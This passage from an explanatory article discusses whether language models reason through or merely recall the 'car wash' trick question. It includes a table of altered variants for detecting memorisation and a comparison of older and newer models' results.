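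Nobody appears to have published results on the original question for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. There is also no published ten-run retest comparable to Wunderlich's, so it is unknown how reliably late-2026 models answer it.

### Changing the question

Even a perfect score in such a retest could come from a remembered answer. A tester can check for this by changing the question and seeing whether the model still answers correctly.

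| Changed version | Right answer | Would a remembered "drive" still work? |
|---|---|---|
| The car wash is 10 or 100 metres away | Drive | Yes |
| The user has to return a rental car across the street | Drive | Yes |
| The user has to get a boat to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore | Sail | No |
| The user wants to buy a gift card at the car wash | Walk | No |

Changing the distance is the weakest check. It can expose a model that depends on the exact original text, but a model that has learned to connect car washes with driving will pass. In Opper's poll with a distance of 100 metres, four of five models chose driving, but this does not show whether they worked out the answer. The rental car question is a somewhat better check because it changes the errand, although "drive" is still the right answer.

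The boat question requires a different answer, so a model has to apply the general point that whatever needs service must get to the place that provides it. A model could have learned that point from articles about the car wash, but this would still be a useful improvement because it would also lead to better advice about boats.

The gift card question tests whether a model applies the lesson too widely. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found a similar problem with questions that look like riddles but have a literal answer. All nine models it tested were less accurate on these than on genuine riddles, and often looked for an inventive solution where none was needed. The researchers also tested whether the models could complete the genuine riddles from partial text, and the results suggested that the models might be recalling answers from memory.

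A model that recognises the car wash question as a trick might likewise recommend driving to buy a gift card. Claude Fable 5 called one version "a classic trick question", but this doesn't prove it had been trained on the question, because Claude Opus 4.6, released before the Mastodon post, also called it "a bit of a trick question".

A model may do better on the famous question than on its variants without having memorized it. Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than the Mastodon post, did better on the original than on BrainBench's variants. However, most of the models tested on both the original and HOB's presence scenarios did better on the scenarios. A tester would therefore need to compare older and newer models on both the original and the variants. If newer models almost always passed the original but were no better than older ones on the variants, contamination or deliberate training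 would be the most likely explanation.

The few results that can be compared don't show this pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "drive" in three polls with the original wording, but it also acted on every presence constraint in Li and colleagues' July tests, so memorization isn't needed to explain its answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro acted on nearly all of those constraints but recommended walking to the car wash in the 35-model poll.
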